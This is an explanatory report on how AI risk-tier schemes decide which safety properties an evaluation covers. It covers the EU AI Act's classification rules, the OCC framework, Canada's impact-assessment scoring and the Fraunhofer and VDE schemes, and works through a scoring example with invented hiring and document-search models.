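# How risk tiers decide which safety properties an AI evaluation must cover

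## Risk tiers, trustworthiness properties and scoring on several criteria

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of tests used to judge whether the system is fit for use or a better choice than the alternatives. Laws and assessment schemes first sort systems into risk tiers by expected harm, and a system's tier determines which duties and tests apply to it. Software that helps a bank decide who gets a loan would normally be in a higher tier than software that tidies the wording of memos, so anyone who wants to deploy it has to prove more about it.

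Many schemes assign risk tiers by a system's intended use, as the European Union's AI Act mostly does, because expected harm depends heavily on what a system is used for. Other schemes assign tiers by capability, based on what a model can do or on a proxy such as the computing power used to train it.

In a November 2026 framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, argued for looking at how a bank uses AI. According to the OCC (2026), a bank's controls could tighten as the potential consequences of a failure grow, and the risk class may rest on those consequences, on how much agency the bank gives the system and on how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication is a poor guide, since a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.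 The OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, following an executive order of the same autumn. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors a bank might consider, including whether anyone can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are. It also notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

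The owner states what the system is for, the scheme assigns that use a tier, the tier determines which tests are required, and a rule turns the results into a verdict. The tier can also affect how the tests are run. In the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may all depend on how material the use is, so a high tier might mean more tests, or the same tests run more often by someone outside the team. An error in the early steps is hard to spot later, because a system placed in too low a tier can pass every required test even though an important one was never run.

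### The properties under test

Each test looks at a property, meaning one aspect of trustworthiness that someone can assess, such as fairness or privacy. Other sources say "dimension" or "characteristic". A common starting point is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drew up over 18 months with more than 240 organisations and offers for voluntary use. Its third chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

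- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST is revising the framework, so the list may change. The agency's AI topic page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*, still links to the framework under its old name.

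Several of NIST's trustworthiness characteristics pair two related properties. Validity means there is evidence that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, while reliability means that it keeps working as it should over a stated period and under stated conditions. A secure system prevents unauthorised access, and a resilient one copes with unexpected events or at least fails gracefully. Transparency is how much people can find out about a system and its outputs, and accountability depends on it. Explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns what the output means to the person reading it. Safety means that the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Privacy includes freedom from intrusion and people's control over facets of their identity. Fairness includes equality and equity,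 and NIST concedes that it is hard to define because perceptions of it differ between cultures and between applications.

Each of the seven properties covers more than any test can measure. In NIST's own example, a system whose predictions are fairly even across demographic groups may still shut out people with disabilities, and a test that compares error rates between groups would miss this. Accountability depends partly on how an organisation runs itself, which no benchmark score for a model can measure. An evaluation's coverage therefore depends on which properties it tests and how much of each property its tests measure, but a column headed "fairness" in a results table shows only which property was tested.

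### Coverage, weight and floor

People often confuse three decisions about a property: whether to test it, how much it should count, and what score is good enough. NIST touches on all three within two paragraphs. It writes that "rarely do all characteristics apply in every setting" (coverage) and that some will matter more than others in a given situation (weight), and it leaves the choice of metrics and precise threshold values to human judgement. A floor is a threshold that sets a minimum on one property that scores on other properties cannot make up for.

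Whether to test a property, how much weight to give it and whether to set a minimum score are largely separate decisions. A company buying recruitment software might test security, give it no weight when comparing vendors, and still reject any vendor that fails the test. It might also weight explainability heavily but accept any score on it, however low. A proposal for "stricter" treatment of fairness in hiring could therefore mean changing any of the three decisions, so it helps to ask which. Requiring a fairness test produces a score, but the score doesn't affect the choice of model until somebody gives it a weight or sets a minimum. A larger weight makes fairness count for more in the overall score, but a model with very poor fairness could still rank first if it does well enough on other criteria. A minimum score prevents that, but gives no extra credit to a model that far exceeds it.

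These decisions also call for different people. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) separates subject matter experts, who advise on how well each option performs, from "decision stakeholders", whose preferences set the weights. The experts should base their advice on objective evidence where it exists and on their own judgement where it doesn't. Under the same division in AI evaluation, testers would report how a model behaves, and someone with authority over the use would decide how much that behaviour matters. One person may play both roles, but should set aside their preferences when advising on performance.

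### The additive model

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria at once. Governments use it for choices such as road routes and environmental policies, where the criteria have no common unit. It starts from a table called the performance matrix, with a row for each option and a column for each criterion. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for British public bodies, has an example of a family choosing a toaster. The columns are price, evenness of toasting, number of drawbacks and a few features such as a warming rack. The family first rules out every toaster below the top two grades for evenness, so this minimum grade is a floor in the sense above.

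The next step is to convert the entries to a common scale, usually 0 to 100. This already requires judgement, because equal improvements in performance need not be equally valuable. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, raising a call system's capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. An AI tester who converts an error rate to a score out of 100 makes the same kind of judgement, whether or not anyone records it. Ratios between scores aren't meaningful because the zero point is set by convention, so a score of 80 is not five times as good as a score of 16.

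Each criterion then receives a weight, the rate at which a gain on it is worth a loss on another, which has meaning only for a stated scale. The weights sum to 1. If s₁, s₂ and so on are an option's scores and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, its overall value V is

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1,

or, more briefly, the sum of weight times score. The guide that replaced the 2009 manual, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), works through a case with four criteria and weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent. Its option A scores 100, 75, 75 and 100, so V = 25 + 37.5 + 7.5 + 15 = 85. Option C scores 80, 100, 40 and 30, and gets 78.5. (An earlier table in the same guide has 40 for the first of C's scores, presumably a slip. With that figure the total drops to 68.5.)

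Analysts call adding up scores across criteria compensatory aggregation, because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low one on another. It is legitimate only if the criteria meet a condition called mutual preferential independence. To check this, Dodgson and colleagues ask whether you can assign preference scores on one criterion without knowing the options' scores on the others. If you can't, the sum may mislead.

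The value of one trustworthiness property sometimes depends on the others. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the rest. Excellent privacy, for example, is worth much less in a model that gets most answers wrong than in one that works. The 2009 manual's remedy is to reject any option below a minimum acceptable level and add up scores only for those that remain. Above the minimum, preferences on one criterion usually stop depending on the others. Setting a minimum for reliability in an AI evaluation would therefore exclude bad models and make the summed scores more defensible for the remaining ones.

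The sum ranks the options, but a regulator also tends to need to know whether any of them is acceptable. Dodgson and colleagues warn that the best option in such an analysis can still be worse than doing nothing, which for AI means deploying none of the models. The choice of scale can hide this. On a local scale, 0 and 100 are the worst and best options on the list, so a fairness score of 100 might belong to the least unfair of three unfair models. A global scale sets its end points by the worst and best performance likely in that type of problem, and a minimum score is meaningful only with end points of this kind. Dropping a criterion can also hide unacceptable performance. Analysts may be tempted to drop one on which every option performs alike, since the ranking stays the same, but the manual advises care even then, and all the models might fail that criterion.

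### Three models and two uses

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A firm is considering three models, A, B and C, and an assessor has scored each on four properties. The scales are global, so a model's scores do not depend on which other models are in the table.

| Model | Reliability | Fairness | Privacy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 80 | 85 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
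| C | 60 | 85 | 90 | 50 |

The firm is considering two uses. In one, the model reads job applications and picks out the people to interview. In the other, an employee types a question and gets back relevant passages from the firm's internal documents. An applicant whom the model wrongly rejects may never find out, let alone get the decision reversed, whereas an employee who gets a poor search result can try again. But the search tool could also cause harm, because it may have access to salary records and medical notes.

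The example simplifies in two ways. First, it uses the same scores for both jobs, so any difference in the verdict must come from the tier, the weights or the floors. A real assessor would need a table for each job, because NIST ties validity to a specific intended use and asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. Being fair to applicants and being fair in document search, for example, are different behaviours. Second, the table covers few properties. Reliability and robustness (maintaining performance in varied circumstances) both fall under NIST's first characteristic, while safety, security, transparency and explainability have no column. If the reliability and robustness tests largely measured the same thing, the table would count it twice and give it more influence than intended.

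Some models can be ranked without weights, because one option dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. No model here dominates any other, but A comes close to dominating B. A scores higher on reliability, privacy and robustness, and B scores higher only on fairness. If the tier for document search did not require a fairness test, A would beat B whatever weights the firm chose.

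## How a system is assigned to a tier

Document search requires a fairness test only in some tiers, so the firm needs to know the tier before it looks at any scores. Under the EU AI Act, the provider determines the tier. A provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A firm that builds its own screening tool on top of model A would be a provider.

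The provider classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documentation. The main guide to classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called the drafts the most detailed material the Commission has published on the subject. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The Commission published them on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing guidelines. It doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. Its help page, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred to draft guidelines in September.

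### Prohibited practices

The provider first checks whether the system does something the Act bans outright. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine such practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. A ban overrides every later step. Neither of the firm's two uses is on the list, though a screening tool that also inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews could well fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work.

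The ninth practice is generating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added it to the Act, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Unusually for the Act, the ban doesn't depend only on the intended purpose, so a provider can't avoid it by leaving the use out of its sales material. A provider may not market a system for making such material. It also may not market any other system whose design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless adequate safeguards are in place.

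### The product-safety route

The next check, under Article 6(1), is for AI in products that EU law already regulates. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists the two conditions a system must meet to be high-risk by this route. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that product must need a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case.

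Tier assignment depends heavily on what counts as a safety component, a term the European Parliament and Council narrowed in 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider's stated purpose therefore settles most cases.

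The same law moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Neither of the firm's tools is a product of this kind or a safety component of one.

### Listed uses and the exemptions

Most office software can only become high-risk through Article 6(2), which refers to a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

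- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas qualifies only if its purpose matches a specific use listed under that area. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission reviews it every year and can amend it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, reports that the first review, published on 22 May 2026, found no immediate need for changes.

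The screening tool is listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The European Commission's draft gives a nearly identical example, a system that scores applicants' answers and produces a ranking used to decide who gets an interview. A system that appreciably influences the hiring decision is covered even if it doesn't make the decision itself. Document search isn't in Annex III, so it isn't high-risk, however sensitive the documents are.

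A listed system can still escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3), if its provider can show that it is intended for at least one of these:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a preparatory task for an assessment

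The exemption is meant for systems that don't materially influence decisions. A system that meets one of the conditions may qualify even if some risk remains, and the provider doesn't have to assess the risk separately, but the European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is procedural. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding is a value judgement, which takes the system out of the exemption. In hiring, the draft exempts tools that schedule interviews or confirm that a lawyer is on the bar register.

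A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. The draft gives the example of software that compares hiring decisions with past patterns. This software can be exempt if it analyses anonymised records of completed decisions, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The firm's screening tool is not exempt, both because it ranks people and because it profiles them to do so.

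### Human involvement and linked components

According to the European Commission, having a recruiter approve every decision doesn't affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because human approval doesn't change what the system is for. Human involvement can help lower the tier only indirectly, as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves finished human work. The OCC, by contrast, lets a bank count close human oversight as a reason for a lower risk class. In the EU, high-risk systems are required to have human oversight, so a provider who could use it to leave the tier would no longer be legally required to keep it.

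Splitting the tool into parts doesn't keep it out of the high-risk tier either. Suppose the firm replaces its screening tool with three agents, one that extracts qualifications from CVs, one that compares them with the job advert and one that drafts the interview list. All three would be high-risk, even though the extraction agent might be exempt on its own. The draft counts components as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, and it extends this rule to agents that act in sequence towards a high-risk purpose.

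A component keeps its exemption if it is separable and doesn't feed anything into the decision. An interview scheduler would qualify. The document search tool might not, if the firm let the screening agents use it to look up former employees' appraisals when those employees reapplied. The search tool would then presumably be part of a high-risk system. A firm therefore has to check the tier again each time it connects one of its tools to another, even if it hasn't changed the tools' code or the models.

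### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 adds transparency duties for certain systems. For example, providers must let people know that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificial. Providers have to check for these duties in every case because they can also apply to high-risk systems, although the usual risk pyramid puts them on a separate level below high risk. A search tool that writes its own summaries may have more to mark than one that only returns existing passages.

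Systems that fall into none of the other tiers have no tier-specific duties, but their providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff.

| Step | Screening applicants | Searching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | No | No |
| Safety component or regulated product | No | No |
| Listed in Annex III | Yes, point 4(a) | No |
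| Exempt under Article 6(3) | No, it ranks and profiles people | Not applicable |
| Transparency duties | If applicants deal with it directly | If it converses or writes text |
| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The tier can affect which model a firm chooses. For document search, the Act requires neither a fairness test nor a privacy test. A firm that tested only whether the tool works would look at reliability and robustness. Model A is ahead on both, so the firm would choose it without having to weight the properties. It would not consider Model C's higher privacy score, which could matter a good deal for a tool with access to medical notes. Data protection law still applies to those notes, but the tier gives the firm no reason to compare the models on privacy.

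The classification also holds only for the purpose the firm has stated. If the firm bought the search tool from a vendor and then began using it to pick candidates, it would change the tool's intended purpose and could take on the provider's obligations. The draft has a stricter rule for general-purpose systems, whose intended purpose can include high-risk uses that the provider hasn't consistently excluded.

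### When the high-risk rules apply

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards, on quality management, only in October 2026.

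Secondary sources give different dates for the adoption of the amending regulation. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, while EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The text in the Official Journal is dated 8 July 2026, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, records as the date of signature. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

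The new dates matter more than an ordinary delay would, because the Act mostly exempts older systems. A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date must meet the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. If a single unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. The firm could start using its screening tool in November 2027, leave the design unchanged and perhaps never have to meet the requirements. Older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

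### A points system instead of a list

Canada's federal government assigns tiers by adding up points. Under the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department that wants to automate administrative decisions must first complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The department gets risk points for factors such as decisions that are hard to reverse or that affect vulnerable people, and mitigation points for measures such as consulting experts or having a process to test the data for bias.

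As of 2025, the scoring worked as follows. Let R be the risk points as a percentage of the maximum, and M the mitigation points as a percentage of theirs. The final score S is

S = R if M is below 80, and S = 0.85 × R if M is 80 or more.

A score of up to 25 per cent puts the project at Level I, up to 50 at Level II, up to 75 at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. Level I is for decisions with little impact that are easy to reverse, and Level IV for very serious and irreversible ones. Four invented projects show how mitigation can change the level:

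| Risk score R | Mitigation score M | Final score S | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 79 | 58 | III |
| 58 | 80 | 0.85 × 58 = 49.3 | II |
| 70 | 100 | 0.85 × 70 = 59.5 | III |
| 85 | 80 | 0.85 × 85 = 72.3 | III |

A project with a risk score (R) of 58 drops one level once its mitigation score (M) reaches 80, but a project with a risk score of 70 stays at Level III even with perfect mitigation. Raising M from 10 to 79 earns no deduction. Since the deduction is never more than 15 per cent of R, mitigation can't lower a project by more than one level.

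The department's duties increase with the level. From Level II upwards, it needs outside peer review. At Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Level III also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and Level IV from the Treasury Board. So in the table's first two rows, one percentage point of mitigation removes the requirement that a person make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the mitigation makes the system safer, but many of the points are for having a process in place, and a documented process to check for bias doesn't show that the system is unbiased.

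Like V, the total is a compensatory score, weighted by the points available for each question. A project could have a severe effect on a small group of people and still reach only Level II if its data are simple and its algorithm is easy to explain. Annex III involves no averaging, since one match is enough to put a system on the list.

Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body, proposed a third design in 2019. Its criticality pyramid sorts systems into five levels by how severe and how likely their potential harm is. Systems at the first level have negligible potential for harm and need no special measures. The second level brings transparency duties and checks after the fact, the third requires approval before use, the fourth requires continuous oversight through a live interface, and the fifth imposes a full or partial ban. The pyramid ties each level to a type of control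 more clearly than the AI Act does, but someone has to judge the severity and likelihood of harm for every system without a list or questionnaire.

### Borderline cases and self-classification

Any set of tiers puts some nearly identical systems in different tiers. In the European Commission's examples, a tool that organises the CVs an employer receives into a database recruiters can search is exempt, while a tool that searches a recruitment agency's own CV database by the recruiter's criteria and generates a shortlist is high-risk. To a recruiter, a list of search results may look much like a shortlist. Similarly, a tool that writes job descriptions from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt, but one that comes up with the qualifications itself is high-risk.

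These thresholds do some good when a provider changes the product to stay below them. Removing the ranking function from a CV tool, for example, gives the tool less influence over who gets hired, but rewriting only the brochure changes the tier without reducing the risk to applicants. The Commission tries to prevent this by requiring a provider to describe the product consistently across all its materials. Canada's 80 per cent threshold has the same problem, because a department just below it can look for whichever mitigation question is easiest to answer with a yes.

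In both systems, the organisation that would bear the extra duties also decides the tier. An EU provider that claims an Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. Parliament and Council kept this duty in 2026 but simplified the form. National authorities can ask for the documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Canadian departments must publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can at least check the answers.

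The EU safeguards have a gap, though. A provider must register a system if it accepts that the system is on the Annex III list and then claims an exemption, but not if it decides that the system was never on the list. An authority would then have to find the system some other way. Misclassifications are therefore easiest to miss when they happen at the earlier step, where the provider describes what the system is for.

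### Fixed categories or scenarios

Novelli, Casolari, Rotolo and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Assessment* that the Act's categories are too static, because risk depends on the scenario in which people use a system as well as on its field of application. They borrow a model from climate science in which risk comes from the interaction of a hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the responses available. They propose assessing specific scenarios on these factors and then weighing the values at stake against each other in a proportionality test.

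For example, the firm's screening tool is in the same tier whether it screens 40 applicants for an internship, with a manager reading every rejected application, or 40,000 people for jobs they urgently need, although the second use is riskier. Its document search tool is in the same tier whether it searches recipes or can reach medical notes. The Article 6(3) exemptions partly address this, because they depend on what a system actually does in a decision. But they can only take a listed use out of the high-risk tier. The Commission has to amend the list to bring in an unlisted use, however dangerous the scenario.

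The best argument for a list is that it is predictable and easy to apply. The firm could classify both its tools in an afternoon from its own documentation, without any test results. To assess scenarios, it would have to estimate exposure and vulnerability before anyone had used the tool, and it would have an incentive to estimate low. Two firms assessing the same product this way could easily end up in different tiers. The European Commission also points out that a limited list spares most systems in the eight areas unnecessary burdens, and that classification has the same effect in every member state.

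This holds for clear cases like the two tools here. It is less convincing near the boundaries, where the provider has to judge whether a tool "materially" influences a decision. The Commission's draft explanation of how to judge this runs to nearly 150 pages. Novelli and his co-authors make a conceptual argument for their method but don't report a trial of it, so there is little evidence that scenario assessments would give more accurate tiers in practice. Such assessments could still be useful for systems outside the list. A firm that places document search in the lowest tier could ask what would happen if the tool showed an employee a colleague's medical notes, and test privacy whether or not the law requires it.

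## How a tier becomes a list of properties to test

The firm now knows that its screening tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act and that its document search tool is not. To plan an evaluation, it also needs a rule for turning a tier into a list of properties. One kind of rule applies the same requirements to every system in the tier. Another rates the risk separately for each property, so a system can count as risky in one respect and harmless in another. A third sets a minimum grade for each property, which rises with the tier. These rules can produce different test plans for the same product.

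### A fixed bundle of requirements

The AI Act sets the same requirements, Articles 9 to 15, for every high-risk system, whether it marks exams or ranks job applicants. Under Article 8, providers take the system's intended purpose and the state of the art into account, so the amount of work needed to meet each requirement can vary a lot. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Articles 8 to 15 on one page as they stood after the 2026 amendments.

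| Article | What the provider must supply | Property or process |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management over the system's whole life, with tests before release | Process |
| 10 | Relevant, representative data, examined for bias | Mostly process, though a tester can measure how representative the data are |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Process |
| 12 | Automatic logs of events | A feature, present or absent |
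| 13 | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output, and instructions for use | Partly measurable |
| 14 | Means for people to oversee, override and stop the system | Partly measurable |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measurable properties |

Only the European Commission's *Article 15* names properties that a tester can score directly. It requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means withstanding outsiders who try to change the system's behaviour, for instance by corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause mistakes. The provider must declare the accuracy level and its metrics in the instructions for use.

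The European Commission's *Article 9* describes a cycle in which the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, adds any risks found by monitoring after release, and takes measures to reduce them. The risk that remains must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article requires the provider to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Setting the threshold in advance prevents a provider from lowering it after a disappointing result, but the provider still chooses it. The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. If applicants are harmed because an employer has nobody to answer complaints, for example, the provider may have no duty to address it.

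Fairness enters the list of properties mainly through the requirements on data. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their data sets for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against any they find. A provider could do this without comparing how often the finished tool rejects equally qualified men and women. Article 13 calls for performance figures for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". No article explicitly requires the comparison, though a diligent provider would make it under Article 9, since discrimination is an obvious risk in hiring.

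Human oversight is harder to classify. A provider can satisfy much of Article 14 with design features, such as a stop button and a way to override the output. A tester could also measure oversight, for example by planting wrongful rejections among the tool's recommendations and counting how many the recruiter reverses. This would reveal automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Article 14 mentions automation bias only as something that the people overseeing the system should be able to stay aware of.

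Three articles address privacy, but none is devoted to it. Article 9 covers it as one of the fundamental rights, Article 10 sets rules on the origin of personal data, and Article 15 includes attacks on confidentiality in its list of attacks. Data protection law covers much of the rest, but it doesn't give the firm a privacy score to put alongside its other scores.

### A separate rating for each property

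The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, a German research institute, took a different approach in its AI Assessment Catalog. Analysing job applications calls for a different evaluation from checking car bodies for defects, argue Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the English version of a catalog first published in 2021. They divide trustworthiness into six "dimensions", or properties:

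- fairness
- autonomy and control, meaning how people and the system share the work and whether users know enough to intervene
- transparency
- reliability, which includes robustness
- safety and security
- data protection, which covers trade secrets as well as personal data

The assessor first rates the need for protection on each dimension as low, medium or high, using a method from German IT security practice. The rating depends on how much damage a failure could do. Damage includes injury, financial loss and non-material harm to users or other affected people, as well as indirect losses to the organisation, such as those from a damaged reputation. If the rating is low, the assessor can leave the dimension out of the rest of the assessment. For example, the assessor might leave out fairness for an industrial application that neither processes personal data nor significantly affects its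 users.

Poretschkin and colleagues never allow a low rating for reliability. They reason that if a malfunction did no harm worth mentioning, the owner might as well replace the system with one that gives random answers. They also argue that a system needs some minimum level of functionality before anyone can assess it meaningfully on the other dimensions. Theirs is the only one of the three designs with an explicit rule that one property always needs testing.

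For every dimension rated medium or high, the assessor works through a set of risk areas, 19 in all. For fairness in the firm's screening tool, the assessor might identify a risk that the tool has learned to favour the kind of people the firm hired in the past, and set the objective that equally qualified applicants have similar chances of an interview. The next step is to turn the objective into a criterion, if possible a number, such as a gap of at most five percentage points between groups. The developer then lists the measures taken, whether in the data, the model, the software around it or its operation. Each needs documentation, a test report or a description of a process as evidence. Finally, the assessor judges whether the measures satisfy the criterion and records any shortfall.

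The five percentage points are invented, because the catalog intentionally sets no thresholds. A number that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. Poretschkin and colleagues compare software that suggests how to complete handwritten words with software that verifies signatures on contracts, where a wrong output is much less acceptable. The assessor has to choose a target range for each metric and justify it. Missing a target doesn't automatically mean failure, because the final step is to weigh gaps and trade-offs across all the dimensions.

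The institute kept this approach when it turned to foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) argues that how strict the requirements on each dimension are depends on the use, not the technology. For instance, software that grants loans has to meet high fairness requirements, while factory quality control typically has lower ones.

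Rating each dimension separately fits the tests to the product more closely than a fixed bundle does, but it also lets the assessor leave out any dimension except reliability. A developer can use the catalog to prepare its own documentation, and it then decides whether fairness needs a test that it would have to pay for. An outside expert who reviews the documentation can challenge a low rating if the developer has explained it.

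Whatever the rating, the catalog concentrates on risks specific to AI and leaves code quality and hardware security to other schemes. It can help an assessor examine AI components one at a time, but it doesn't address how they interact. If the firm replaced its screening tool with three agents, each could get a good assessment even though errors built up as they passed work to one another.

### A minimum grade for each property

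The third approach came from a German project led by VDE, an engineering association, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. The AI Ethics Impact Group (2020) proposed five classes that "correspond to increasing regulatory requirements". They range from class 0, where a system needs no ethical assessment, to class 4, where nobody should use an algorithmic decision-making system.

The group combined the classes with a label that describes the product. VDE (2022) modelled the label on the energy labels of household appliances, with a separate grade from A to G for each property. A product might get an A for privacy, a B for fairness and a D for transparency. With separate grades, a buyer can see that this product is strong on privacy but weak on transparency, which an average would hide.

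The grades come from a tree with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. If the value is transparency, a criterion might be that users can find out where the training data came from, an indicator might be whether the developer has documented the sources, and the observables would be the possible answers, from full public documentation to none. Assessors start with the observables and combine the results into a grade for each criterion, then for each value.

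In April 2022, VDE published this method as a specification, VDE SPEC 90012. VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. It is a way to describe a product, and the requirements come from elsewhere. According to the ADR Association's page of the same title, consumers, companies and government bodies can use the description to define what they require. To get from a class to a list of tests, somebody therefore has to decide which grades each class needs. A regulator might choose minimums like these, which are invented:

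| Value | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | F | D | C |
| Accountability | F | D | B |
| Privacy | E | C | B |
| Fairness | none | D | B |
| Reliability | E | C | B |

Each minimum grade determines what must be tested, since nobody can show that a product deserves at least a C for a value without assessing the product on that value. A value without a minimum, like fairness in class 1, can go untested. The table also specifies how good the product must be, which neither the AI Act nor the Fraunhofer catalog does in numbers or grades. These requirements are clear only if a grade means the same thing for different products, and a C for reliability may be hard to compare between a search tool and a medical device.

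A later version of the label has a different list of properties. The Spanish trade site Casadomo (2024) reported that a joint specification grades systems on six principles, including human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and social and environmental well-being. The specification builds on the VDE document, an IEEE certification programme and a framework called Positive AI. Accountability, one of VDE's five values, is no longer a separate heading. A product could therefore lose its accountability grade under the later version, even if the product hasn't changed.

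### The designs applied to the two tools

Suppose a sensible assessor applies the Fraunhofer catalog, and a regulator using the invented minimums puts applicant screening in class 3 and document search in class 1. The table shows what each design would then probably leave untested.

| Design | Applicant screening | Document search |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bundle (AI Act) | Privacy as a property in its own right, and possibly differences in outcomes between groups | Everything |
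| Separate ratings (Fraunhofer) | Interaction between AI components, and any dimension wrongly rated low | Autonomy and control, transparency and perhaps fairness |
| Minimum grades (VDE's five values) | Security and human oversight, unless the criteria for another value include them | The same, plus fairness |

The gap in the AI Act's bundle could affect which model a provider chooses. If the reliability scores in the firm's table count as the accuracy results, Model A leads on both accuracy (90 points) and robustness (85), but has the lowest fairness score of the three, at 40. A provider that checked fairness only by examining the data sets could choose A without seeing the fairness score that would have made it hesitate.

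Under the Fraunhofer catalog, the assessor would almost certainly examine fairness and data protection for the screening tool, which judges people by their CVs. The safety and security rating needs care. Software that reads CVs can't physically injure anyone, so a hurried assessor might rate the whole dimension low. The assessment would then skip the risk area on falsified data and manipulation, even though applicants have an obvious motive to manipulate the tool. The assessor would still test corrupted or manipulated inputs, but only because the catalog puts those tests under reliability.

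For document search, the Act does not require the firm to test anything. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council widened the legal basis for looking for bias in systems outside the high-risk tier. Providers and deployers of these systems may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. The provision makes clear that they are not obliged to do so.

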